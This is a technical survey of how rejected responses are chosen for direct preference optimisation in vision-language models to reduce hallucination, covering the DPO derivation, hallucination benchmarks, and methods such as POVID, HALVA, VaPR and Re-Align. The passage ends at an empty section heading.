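# Choosing rejected responses in preference optimisation for vision-language models

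## What a rejected response does in training

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts such a model after its main training. The trainer collects pairs of responses to the same image and question, marks one response in each pair as preferred and the other as rejected, and updates the model so that the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for text-only models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In VLMs, it has mainly been used to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the image contradicts or does not support.

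Preferred responses have a fairly obvious source, since a person or a stronger model can write or check a correct description. The source of rejected responses is less obvious because a photograph has a few good answers and any number of bad ones, and researchers disagree about which bad ones are worth training on. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know how a VLM produces text and how the DPO loss treats the rejected response in a pair.

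### Answering from the image and answering from habit

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical VLM into three components. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, the visual tokens. A connecting module maps these into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then takes the visual tokens and the question and produces the response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 still commonly used for experiments in this field, joins the image encoder CLIP to the language model Vicuna and comes in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

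Write $m$ for the image, $x$ for the question and $y$ for the response. The policy $\pi$ is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses, and the log probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x,m)=\sum_i \log \pi(y_i\mid x,m,y_{<i})$$

Each token depends on both the image and the text so far, $y_{<i}$. When the text alone makes the next token nearly certain, the model can produce it whatever the image shows. Visual grounding is the degree to which a response depends on the image rather than on what is usual in text.

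In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) measured the influence of text on captioning models older than today's VLMs. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then compared both models' predictions with the captioning models' mistakes. One captioning model described a photograph of food as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", though there was no fork. The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model ranked "fork" as the most likely next word. The captioning models that hallucinated more also made errors that agreed more with the text-only model.

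VLMs have a similar habit. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) examined four of them on COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects from which developers had built much of the models' training data. Between 42 and 55 percent of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO. In pictures that contained a dining table, 56 to 66 percent were among the ten objects that most often appear with one. These correlations do not show that the models ignored the image in any given case. Rohrbach and colleagues named both misreading of the image and language habit as leading causes of hallucination.

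A question can also presuppose an object that isn't in the image. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used a photograph of a parked motorcycle and asked for the gender of the person riding it. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version trained further on human-written data answered that the rider was a man.

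Sun and colleagues trace part of the problem to training by imitation. The people or models who write the training answers do not know what the VLM can make out in an image, so imitating their answers trains the VLM to guess. An experiment by Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) in *RLHF-V* fits this account. They fine-tuned their VLM on 1,200 long image descriptions from GPT-4V, a much stronger model at the time. The VLM then mentioned many more objects, and human evaluators found hallucinations in 75.3 percent of its responses, against 55.5 percent without those descriptions. Training on correct answers alone can therefore leave a model worse off. A rejected response gives the model an explicit example of what not to write, which imitation does not provide.

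### From reward to the DPO loss

Suppose a function $r(x,m,y)$ scores how good a response is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the approach from which DPO descends, looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, less a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,m,y)]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x,m)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,m)\big]$$

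The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference. Writing the penalty out and gathering terms turns the objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,m)\,\exp(r(x,m,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

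The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Call its sum over all responses $Z(x,m)$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,m)=\frac{1}{Z(x,m)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,m)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,m,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective now equals $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\|\pi^*]+\beta\log Z(x,m)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy: each response keeps its reference probability, scaled up or down according to its reward. Solving for the reward gives

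$$r(x,m,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x,m)+\log Z(x,m)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,m)\big]$$

In practice nobody has $r$. What trainers have is a record of which response someone preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,m,y_w)-r(x,m,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. When one reward is subtracted from the other, $\beta\log Z(x,m)$ cancels, because both responses answer the same question about the same image. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences yields the DPO loss:

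$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(M)],\qquad M=\beta\rho(y_w,m)-\beta\rho(y_l,m)$$

Here $\rho(y,m)$ is the log probability of a response under the policy $\pi_\theta$ minus its log probability under the reference model. Each of the two terms in $M$ is the implicit reward of a response. $M$ is the margin, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. There is no longer an explicit penalty, and the KL constraint is imposed only implicitly, through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

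The loss needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues sampled both responses from the reference model before collecting preferences, but the loss can be computed on any two texts, and much of the work on VLMs obtains at least one of the responses another way.

### The gradient

Differentiating the loss shows what a single pair does to the model:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma(-M)}_{\text{weight}}\Big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)}_{\text{push up}}-\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,m)}_{\text{push down}}\Big)\Big]$$

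Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes up the log probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one. The weight sets the strength of both pushes.

Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin are zero, and the weight is 0.5. This holds for every pair, even if the model would never have written the rejected response. The weight depends on how far training has moved the two probabilities, not on where they began. As the margin grows, the weight shrinks, to about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, and the pair has less effect. If the margin turns negative, the weight rises, to 0.88 at a margin of −2.

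Yang and colleagues use $\beta=0.1$ in their main experiments. At that value, a margin of 2 requires the log probabilities of the two responses to move 20 units apart. The preferred response might gain 5 while the rejected one loses 15. The margin is also 2 if the preferred response loses 5 and the rejected one loses 25, a pattern called likelihood displacement. Pushing down the rejected response also doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. When the rejected response was already unlikely, much of it can go to the model's most likely output, which is called the squeezing effect.

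Because each response's score is a sum over its tokens, the terms for any shared opening words cancel, and the training signal starts at the first token where the two responses differ. After that point, even shared words contribute, because the text before them differs. The choice of rejected response therefore determines which words training pushes the model away from. It also affects how quickly the margin grows, and so how long the pair keeps influencing training.

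### One photograph, five rejected halves

A variation on Rohrbach and colleagues' broccoli photograph illustrates the options. The picture shows a plate of broccoli and carrots on a table, with a spoon beside the plate and no fork. The question is "What is on the table?" and the preferred response is "A plate of broccoli and carrots, with a spoon beside it."

| Rejected half | Image in the rejected half | Response in the rejected half | Origin |
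|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated answer | Original | "Two men are riding a motorcycle down a street." | Another example in the data set |
| Injected error | Original | "A plate of broccoli and tomatoes, with a spoon beside it." | An editor, usually another language model, writes a mistake into the right answer |
| The model's own mistake | Original | "A plate of broccoli and carrots, with a fork beside it." | The VLM answers the question in the ordinary way |
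| Provoked error | Original | "A bowl of salad, with a fork and a glass of water." | The VLM answers after someone has blurred the photograph; the training pair uses the clear one |
| Changed image | The same table with a fork in place of the spoon | "A plate of broccoli and carrots, with a spoon beside it." | An image editor alters the picture; the response stays as it was |

The unrelated answer is wrong in every word, and the model is unlikely to have produced it. The injected error is a single wrong word chosen by the editor. The fork is the model's own error, and the evidence about language habit suggests it is a likely one. The provoked error also comes from the model, but the model may make it only when the picture is poor.

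Pairs with a changed image work differently from the rest. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as keeping the response fixed so that only the visual input differs. The gradient then pushes up the probability of the spoon sentence given the original photograph and pushes down the probability of the same sentence given the altered one. Making the sentence more or less likely by the same amount for both pictures would not change the margin, so the model's output has to depend on the picture for the margin to widen. The derivation is less rigorous, though, because $\beta\log Z(x,m)$ and $\beta\log Z(x,m')$ need not be equal for two different images, so they no longer cancel. Yang and colleagues, who use image pairs alongside ordinary ones, still leave these terms out.

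### On-policy and off-policy

Arguments about these options rely heavily on the term "on-policy", which has two senses. In the strict sense, used in reinforcement learning, data are on-policy when they come from the current policy and become off-policy once an update changes it. Liu and colleagues follow this sense by sampling 16 responses from the current model at each training step.

Yang and colleagues use a looser definition, arguing that fine-tuning does not change a model's sampling probabilities much. They count a response as on-policy, whoever wrote it, if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,m)>\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive threshold. The threshold is hard to apply literally because the probability of a whole response shrinks with its length. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 60-token response has a probability of less than two in a million. When Yang and colleagues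 measure how far responses lie from the model, they use the average log probability per token.

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) sample new responses after each round of training, so the responses are strictly on-policy at the start of a round and less so towards its end. They use "off-policy" to mean data that external models generated before training.

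Under the strict definition, the fork sentence is on-policy only until the next update. Under the looser definition, it stays on-policy throughout training, and the tomato sentence may also qualify if the reference model assigns it enough probability. The VLM wrote the provoked error for a blurred photograph, so it is not a sample from $\pi(\cdot\mid x,m)$ for the clear one. It can still count under the looser definition if it is probable enough when the model is given the clear photograph.

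### Measures of hallucination

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of benchmarks. The oldest measure among them is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues devised for captions of COCO photographs. It matches the words of a caption, through a list of synonyms, to COCO's 80 object categories and compares them with the objects that the labels and human captions record:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

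$\text{CHAIR}_i$ is the object-level score and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is the response-level score; lower is better for both. The fork sentence mentions three COCO objects (broccoli, carrot and fork; plates are not a category), so its object-level score is one third. The tomato sentence scores zero because tomatoes are not a category either. CHAIR also misses errors of colour, number or position. This is a large gap, since only 41.2 percent of the corrections concerned objects when Yu, Yao and colleagues had annotators correct a VLM's responses.

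The scores also depend on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the captions grew about 40 percent longer and the response-level score rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent. Researchers still use both formulas, as in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026).

Object HalBench is a more standard form of CHAIR. In Yu, Yao and colleagues' version, a VLM describes 300 COCO images in response to eight prompts, and ChatGPT extracts the objects from each description. The response-level rate is the number of responses with a hallucinated object divided by the number that mention any COCO object. The mention-level rate is the number of false mentions divided by all mentions of COCO objects. For the same LLaVA-1.5-7B before preference training, Yang and colleagues report a response-level rate of 55.7 percent, while Liu and colleagues, who extract the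 objects with GPT-4o, report 51.4 percent. Because details of the set-up affect the rates, it is safer to compare results within a paper than across papers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *AMBER* from 1,004 images with their own, fuller annotations. The VLM receives the prompt "Describe this image", and software picks out the nouns without help from a language model. Let $R$ be the set of objects that the response mentions and $A$ the set that annotators found in the image. For each response,

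$$\text{CHAIR}=1-\frac{|R\cap A|}{|R|},\qquad \text{Cover}=\frac{|R\cap A|}{|A|},\qquad \text{Hal}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if CHAIR}\neq 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Hal, the hallucination rate, is the share of responses with at least one hallucination. Cover, or coverage, is the share of the objects in an image that the response mentions, averaged over all responses. A fourth score, Cog, counts mentions of absent objects that annotators had marked as likely to be imagined. AMBER also has a separate set of yes/no questions.

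If the annotators list a plate, broccoli, carrots, a spoon and a table, the fork sentence has a CHAIR of 1/4, a Cover of 3/5 and a Hal of 1. The reply "A plate of broccoli" has a CHAIR and a Hal of zero, but a Cover of only 2/5. A model can therefore improve its hallucination scores by mentioning fewer objects. Liu and colleagues combine coverage and hallucination in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus CHAIR.

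MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, tests answers to open questions instead of descriptions. It has 96 image-question pairs of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and questions about absent objects. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6. The benchmark's score is the average rating, and its hallucination rate is the share of answers rated below 3. With 96 questions, one answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

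The original judge receives a list of object names and a human answer, but not the image. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with people in 94 percent of cases when it judged two models. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports disagreement with the original judge's scores in about 20 percent of the cases checked by hand, and switches to a judge that receives the image. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

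POPE, which Li and colleagues proposed partly because CHAIR was unstable, consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Each of its three versions has six questions for each of 500 images, and half the questions concern absent objects. The random version uses randomly chosen absent objects, the popular version uses the most frequent objects in the data set that are absent from the image, and the adversarial version uses the absent objects that most often occur together with those in the image. A fork would be a natural adversarial question for the broccoli photograph. The usual scores are accuracy, precision, recall and F1. F1 alone can mislead. LLaVA answered yes to 95 percent of the random questions and reached an F1 of 68.7 with an accuracy of 54.4 percent.

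POPE takes its labels from COCO, and some of them are wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the images and found that the ranking of models changed notably. The corrected set also drops ambiguous questions, leaving 2,684 of the 3,000 in the adversarial version. For accurate systems, the faulty labels can outnumber the real mistakes. In *SpecLook* (2026), 234 of the answers that the system gave after a single view of the image were wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, and another 41 were answers to questions dropped as ambiguous.

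## The case for writing errors into correct answers

The tomato sentence differs from the preferred response in a single word. Whoever writes an error into a correct answer like this knows where the error is and why it is wrong. When a VLM produces its own wrong answer, a person or another model has to find the mistake, and may miss it or flag something true. Because the rest of the tomato sentence matches the preferred response, the pair should also carry information about carrots and tomatoes and very little else.

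### POVID and HALVA

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) argued in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* that when a judge ranks two responses sampled from a VLM, both may be wrong, and training then raises the probability of the less bad one. Their method, POVID, uses existing answers as the preferred responses and generates only the rejected ones. The preferred responses came from 17,000 examples in LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a dataset already used to train LLaVA.

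GPT-4V wrote the errors into image descriptions by adding objects that often accompany those in the picture, changing the relations between objects, or altering attributes such as colour. For a photograph of two men in a small boat with a television on board, it added fishing poles to the description, described the standing man as sitting, and said that both men were watching the television when only one was. For questions that call for reasoning, it put errors into the reasoning and changed the final answer only where the new reasoning required it.

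POVID also draws on the model's own errors, which it provokes by adding noise to the image. At each position, the model receives the noisy image and the preferred response up to that point, and its most probable next token goes into the rejected response. For example, after the words "there are a knife and", a noisy image made "fork" more probable than the correct word, "plate". With more noise, the most probable word was "pixel". POVID does this during training, so the errors change as the model does.

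With $\rho$ as in the DPO loss, write $y_t$ for GPT-4V's edited response, $\tilde m$ for the noisy image and $y_n$ for the response it provokes. The margin in POVID's loss has three terms:

$$M=\alpha\,\rho(y_w,m)-\beta_1\,\rho(y_t,m)-\beta_2\,\rho(y_n,\tilde m)$$

The last term still contains the noisy image, so training lowers the probability of "fork" given that image and only indirectly affects its probability given the clear one.

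Zhou and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested each ingredient separately:

| Rejected responses | CHAIR, response level | CHAIR, object level | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 |
| GPT-4V's edits | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.04 |
| Errors provoked by noise | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.19 |
| Both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.90 |

The edits alone account for most of the improvement. The full method adds an epoch of training, which may explain part of the remaining gain, and without a coverage score we cannot tell whether the descriptions also mention fewer real objects. The effect looks smaller elsewhere. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench of 40.4 percent for POVID, against 52.3 percent for the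 original model. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate is slightly higher with POVID, at 56.2 percent against 52.7 percent, a difference of three or four answers.

HALVA, which appeared in May 2024, edits only phrases and adapts the loss to these edits. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) built about 21,500 pairs on images from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed object labels. Gemini Vision Pro wrote the correct responses with the help of the labels. The rejected responses replace phrases one for one. In a description of a skateboarder, jeans became sneakers, skateboarding became rollerblading and the skate park became a roller rink. Some replacements came from a list of objects that often appear together, and others from a language model. About 1,500 pairs were yes/no questions with the answer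 reversed.

Where the ordinary DPO loss scores whole responses, HALVA compares only the altered phrases. Let $P(c_i)$ be the probability of the $i$-th correct phrase, given the image, the question and the preceding text, and $P(h_i)$ that of the phrase which replaced it. For $N$ altered phrases, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_a=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{P(c_i)}{P(c_i)+P(h_i)}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\log P(c_i)-\log P(h_i)\big)$$

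The second form uses the same logistic function as DPO, but applies it phrase by phrase and without the reference model. The reference model appears instead in a separate KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point token by token. When Sarkar and colleagues cut the penalty's weight from 0.4 to 0.01, the trained model captioned a painting with an endless loop of white houses and pink houses.

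On AMBER, HALVA lowered the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 36.4 to 32.2 percent and raised coverage from 51 to 53 percent, so the improvement did not come from mentioning fewer objects. The 13B model's hallucination rate hardly changed, from 30.5 to 30.4 percent. The larger gains were on AMBER's yes/no questions, where F1 rose from 74.7 to 83.4 for the 7B model and from 73.1 to 86.5 for the 13B model.

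Sarkar and colleagues trained HA-DPO, an earlier method with a sequence-level DPO loss, on their edited pairs. The object-level CHAIR score was 14.6, worse than the 11.0 that HA-DPO reached with its own data and the 11.7 of HALVA. F1 on AMBER's questions was 77.7, against 78.1 with HA-DPO's own data. So in this test the edited pairs had no general advantage under a loss that scores whole responses, and HALVA's results depend on combining small edits with a loss applied only to the edited parts.

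Neither data set matches the ideal of one deliberate mistake. HALVA's detailed descriptions average 71 words and contain about eleven altered phrases each.

### How VaPR edits an answer

*VaPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) presents the most careful version of the approach. It starts from LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 training examples and builds the pairs in three stages.

The first stage removes material unsuitable for editing, such as multiple-choice questions, text-only tasks and questions about writing in the image. It keeps yes/no questions but turns their answers into full sentences. About 270,000 examples remain.

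The second stage sorts these examples into ten categories by keyword. Questions containing "where" go to spatial reasoning, and those containing "how many" go to counting. Questions that match several categories go to a mixed group, and those that match none go to a general category for objects and actions. Wadhawan and colleagues then draw a sample from each category. Counting makes up 16.7 percent of the final data, and image descriptions make up 6.7 percent. The correct answers to the yes/no questions are split evenly between "yes" and "no".

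GPT-4o edits the answers in the third stage, using a separate prompt for each category. Its instructions are to change only the colours in the colour category and only the numbers in the counting category. Every prompt also requires the result to be realistic and "linguistically very similar" to the original. General prompts had worked less well, because the editor made changes unrelated to the question or wrote longer answers. A typical edit changes "four" to "six" in "There are four planes visible in the image". Some edits change more, such as one that turned an answer about a toilet outdoors among grass and trees into one about a toilet indoors, with white-tiled walls and a sink.

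GPT-4o writes the errors from the question and the correct answer, without the image. Wadhawan and colleagues justify this by arguing that language models understand text more reliably than VLMs understand images. For example, if the correct answer describes a green counter, GPT-4o can make it wrong by changing "green" to "yellow", which doesn't require the image.

An editor that works through thousands of questions tends to reuse the same few colours and numbers. A model trained on the results could learn to avoid those values regardless of the image. VaPR counters this with a penalty list for colours, counts and descriptions. GPT-4o reports each new value it has used, a script tallies them, and after every ten edits the most common values go on the list. If an edit uses a forbidden value, GPT-4o tries again, and if that fails too, the example returns to the pool to be retried later with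 a different list. In one example, yellow, black, green, purple and several other colours were forbidden, and GPT-4o changed an orange, blue and silver subway train to pink, turquoise and white.

For descriptions, VaPR adds a step in which GPT-4o breaks the text into triplets of an element, a type of property and the phrase that expresses it. The script picks between half and three quarters of the triplets at random, and GPT-4o rewrites those phrases. A long description in VaPR therefore contains many errors, much as in HALVA, so the ideal of a single error holds mainly for short answers.

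The finished set has 30,000 pairs and cost about $300 to generate. Annotators, including the authors, checked 500 pairs spread across the categories, with three people deciding whether each rejected response was a genuine hard negative or too similar to the preferred one. They judged 97 percent to be hard negatives, with agreement of 0.86 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. If the remaining 3 percent is representative, training on the full set penalises about 900 answers that are not clearly wrong. The annotators judged only content, so their verdict confirms that the rejected responses contain errors but does not show whether a VLM would make them.

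### When style or length gives the answer away

Besides offering precision, small edits keep the phrasing and length of the two responses nearly the same. If every rejected response in a data set comes from GPT-4V and every preferred one from another writer, the two will differ in phrasing and length as well as in accuracy. The DPO loss falls whenever the margin between preferred and rejected responses grows, regardless of which difference causes it.

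In an example from Wadhawan and colleagues, the preferred response is the sentence about four visible planes, and a badly made rejected response reads "Five planes can be seen in the image." The number is wrong, but the sentence structure also differs. If a longer rejected response contained ten tokens that were merely typical of its writer, and training lowered the log probability of each by 2, those tokens alone would produce a margin of 2 with $\beta=0.1$. The pair would then lose most of its weight before the wrong number had contributed to the margin.

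To see how exposed existing data sets are, Wadhawan and colleagues measured the edit distance and length gap between the responses in each pair. The edit distance is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one response into the other, and the length gap is the difference in tokens. They compared VaPR with POVID and HA-DPO, for which a large proprietary model supplied the annotations, and with RLAIF-V and CSR, which take responses from the VLM itself.

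| Data set | Edit distance, all pairs | Edit distance, long responses | Average length gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 19 | 3 |
| POVID | 30 | 53 | 16 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 65 | 18 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 76 | 15 |
| CSR | 97 | 97 | 27 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison because VaPR consists largely of short answers, which leave little room for edits, while CSR has only responses of more than 100 tokens. VaPR still has by far the smallest distance among long responses. Length is still a clue to which response was rejected, though. The rejected response is the longer one in 79 percent of VaPR's pairs, about the same share as in POVID (76 percent), but the excess averages one token in VaPR and 13 in POVID.

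Wadhawan and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 VaPR pairs and, in a separate run with the same settings, on POVID's 17,000. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. It rose quickly to 1 with POVID, but with VaPR it rose slowly and never reached 1. They take the early saturation as a sign that the model was separating POVID's pairs by length and style.

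That reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. They also point out that POVID's rejected responses are less probable under the reference model. This cannot raise the reward accuracy by itself, because the margin starts at zero for every pair. POVID's pairs also differ in about five times as many words, which gives the margin more words over which to grow, even if every difference is a real error. A cleaner test would be to rewrite POVID's preferred responses in GPT-4V's style, keep the errors, and check whether the saturation disappears.

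Results from the trained models give some indirect support. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored higher on nine of ten benchmarks after training on VaPR's 10,000 pairs than after training on POVID's 17,000. The exception was POPE, the only one devoted to object hallucination, where it scored 85.2 with VaPR and 85.9 with POVID.

### Results on benchmarks

With all 30,000 pairs, the average relative gain over the ten benchmarks was 6.5 percent for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0 percent for Qwen2VL and 1.5 percent for Qwen2.5VL, the newest and strongest of the three families. The gains were smaller for better starting models.

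| Model | Average gain (%) | POPE, before and after | NaturalBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7 | 85.9 → 85.4 | 12.7 → 14.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6 | 86.0 → 86.3 | 14.9 → 18.2 |
| Qwen2VL-2B | 5 | 86.5 → 88.3 | 24.3 → 25.7 |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 3 | 87.3 → 87.3 | 30.8 → 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 2 | 86.3 → 86.4 | 25.4 → 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 1 | 86.3 → 86.9 | 32.0 → 32.8 |

An average of relative gains gives more weight to each point gained on a benchmark with a low starting score. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, about three quarters of the total relative gain comes from NaturalBench and two sets of open questions that GPT-4 grades. Scores on most of the other benchmarks changed by less than a point. None of the ten benchmarks measures hallucination in free descriptions, as CHAIR and AMBER do, so VaPR's results are evidence more about visual question answering in general than about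 hallucination.

VaPR's rejected responses matter. When Wadhawan and colleagues trained the same models to imitate only the preferred responses, scores went down. Qwen2.5VL-7B fell from 32.0 to 23.8 on NaturalBench. Preference optimisation used the same preferred responses, so its gains cannot come from them alone.

NaturalBench also tests whether a model is biased towards answering "yes". It pairs two similar images with two questions whose correct answers differ between the images, so a model that always says "yes" will fail. The original models all leaned towards "yes". After training on VaPR, they said "no" more often than "yes", especially LLaVA-1.5-13B. Wadhawan and colleagues credit better perception and reasoning, which fits the rise in NaturalBench scores. The mix of answers in the training data may be a simpler contributing cause, since "no" is the preferred answer in half of VaPR's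 yes/no pairs, whereas LLaVA's original training data consisted mostly of questions with the answer "yes".

HALVA provides a partial test of the simpler cause. On HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images and charts, it cut the yes bias of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 0.31 to 0.17, where zero means no bias. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a version without the 1,500 reversed yes/no answers. That version scored an F1 of 74.1 on AMBER's yes/no questions, no better than the original model, and adding the reversed answers raised the score to 83.4. A run on fewer descriptions, again without yes/no pairs, scored 79.8, so the measurement is noisy. Still, a small number of reversed answers seems to account for much of the improvement on questions of this type.

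### Making the errors plausible

An editor that cannot see the image may write errors that a reader could spot without seeing it. In one VaPR pair, a predominantly white living room and its white furniture were changed to turquoise. Most readers would guess that the turquoise room was the invented one. A model can widen the margin on such a pair by relying on what is usual in text, a habit that the training should weaken. The penalty list may make this worse, because it rules out common colours first, so the editor turns to rarer ones.

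Incoherent edits have the same weakness. Wadhawan and colleagues repeated their procedure with Qwen3-32B, an open model, as the editor. Models trained on its pairs performed 99 percent as well as those trained on GPT-4o's, but Qwen3 sometimes changed one part of a description without changing the parts that depended on it. In one of GPT-4o's edits, by contrast, a bathroom with a large bathtub consistently became a kitchen with a large oven. Wadhawan and colleagues dropped image descriptions and general reasoning from the Qwen3 version of the data.

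Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RE-ALIGN*, object to corrupting correct answers directly because this tends to produce hallucinations that no model would have. They let the VLM choose the wrong words instead. GPT-4o mini takes a correct response and blanks out the words for objects, attributes and relations. A search through the training images then finds the one most similar to the original by comparing their vectors from an image encoder. The VLM fills in the blanks while looking at that image instead of the original.

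For the broccoli photograph, the search might return another plate of vegetables with a fork. The VLM would complete "A plate of [blank] and [blank], with a [blank] beside it" using that image, producing a believable mistake about the original. The sentence frame comes from the editor, but the error is provoked, since the model makes it only because someone swapped the picture.

The completion might also turn out to be correct. Re-Align therefore converts both responses to vectors and uses the completion as a rejected response only if their cosine similarity is below 0.95. Otherwise it tries the next most similar image. However, a completion can differ in meaning without being wrong. In Xing and colleagues' illustration of the process, a man and a dog who were "jogging or walking" along the shore end up "walking or standing" there, which is hard to call an error.

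Lowering the threshold to 0.85 requires a bigger difference between the two responses. This raised the score on the random version of POPE from 88.65 to 88.96 but lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 68.10 to 67.04. With the threshold at 0.95, Re-Align improved LLaVA-1.5-7B on all three versions of POPE, but only by 0.51, 0.20 and 0.06 points, which is less than the error in POPE's labels. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained more, between 0.6 and 2 points. Re-Align also trains on the retrieved image as a rejected image, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the more plausible errors.

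Another option is to check the edit against an image. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes a pipeline that edits the response and the image together, then uses a verifier to confirm that the new image shows the intended change and that the new response describes it. The pipeline discards the failures, so each remaining edited response is wrong for the original image but right for the edited one.

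Wu and colleagues focus on which words to change. In their method, entity-centric multimodal preference optimisation (EMPO), GPT-4o mini picks out the entities mentioned in the question and the response, and an object detector locates them in the image. An image generator removes 30 percent of them or replaces them with wrong but common objects. GPT-4o mini also changes the corresponding words in the question, along with related attributes and relations. Rules and a comparison of word vectors ensure that each edit changes the meaning but keeps the sentence structure. Wu and colleagues added this control after noticing that text modified by GPT drifted from the original style and that performance suffered, which independently supports VaPR's concern about style.

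For the examples it takes from POVID, EMPO does not write the rejected response directly. It gives the VLM the altered image and question and records the answer. The selected words then receive extra weight in the loss:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x,m)=(1-\alpha)\sum_{i\notin E}\log\pi(y_i\mid x,m,y_{<i})+\alpha\sum_{i\in E}\log\pi(y_i\mid x,m,y_{<i})$$

Here $E$ is the set of positions that hold entity words. At $\alpha=0.5$ all words count equally, as in ordinary DPO. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, only the entity words count, which brings the loss close to HALVA's comparison of phrases. Wu and colleagues report that EMPO cut hallucination rates by 85.9 percent on Object HalBench and 49.8 percent on MMHal-Bench. However, EMPO also combines preferences over images, questions and responses, and one of its two training sets is RLAIF-V, whose developers had already brought LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate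 down to 8.5 percent on Object HalBench. The reductions are therefore weak evidence about the effect of weighting entity words alone.

### Errors the model would not make

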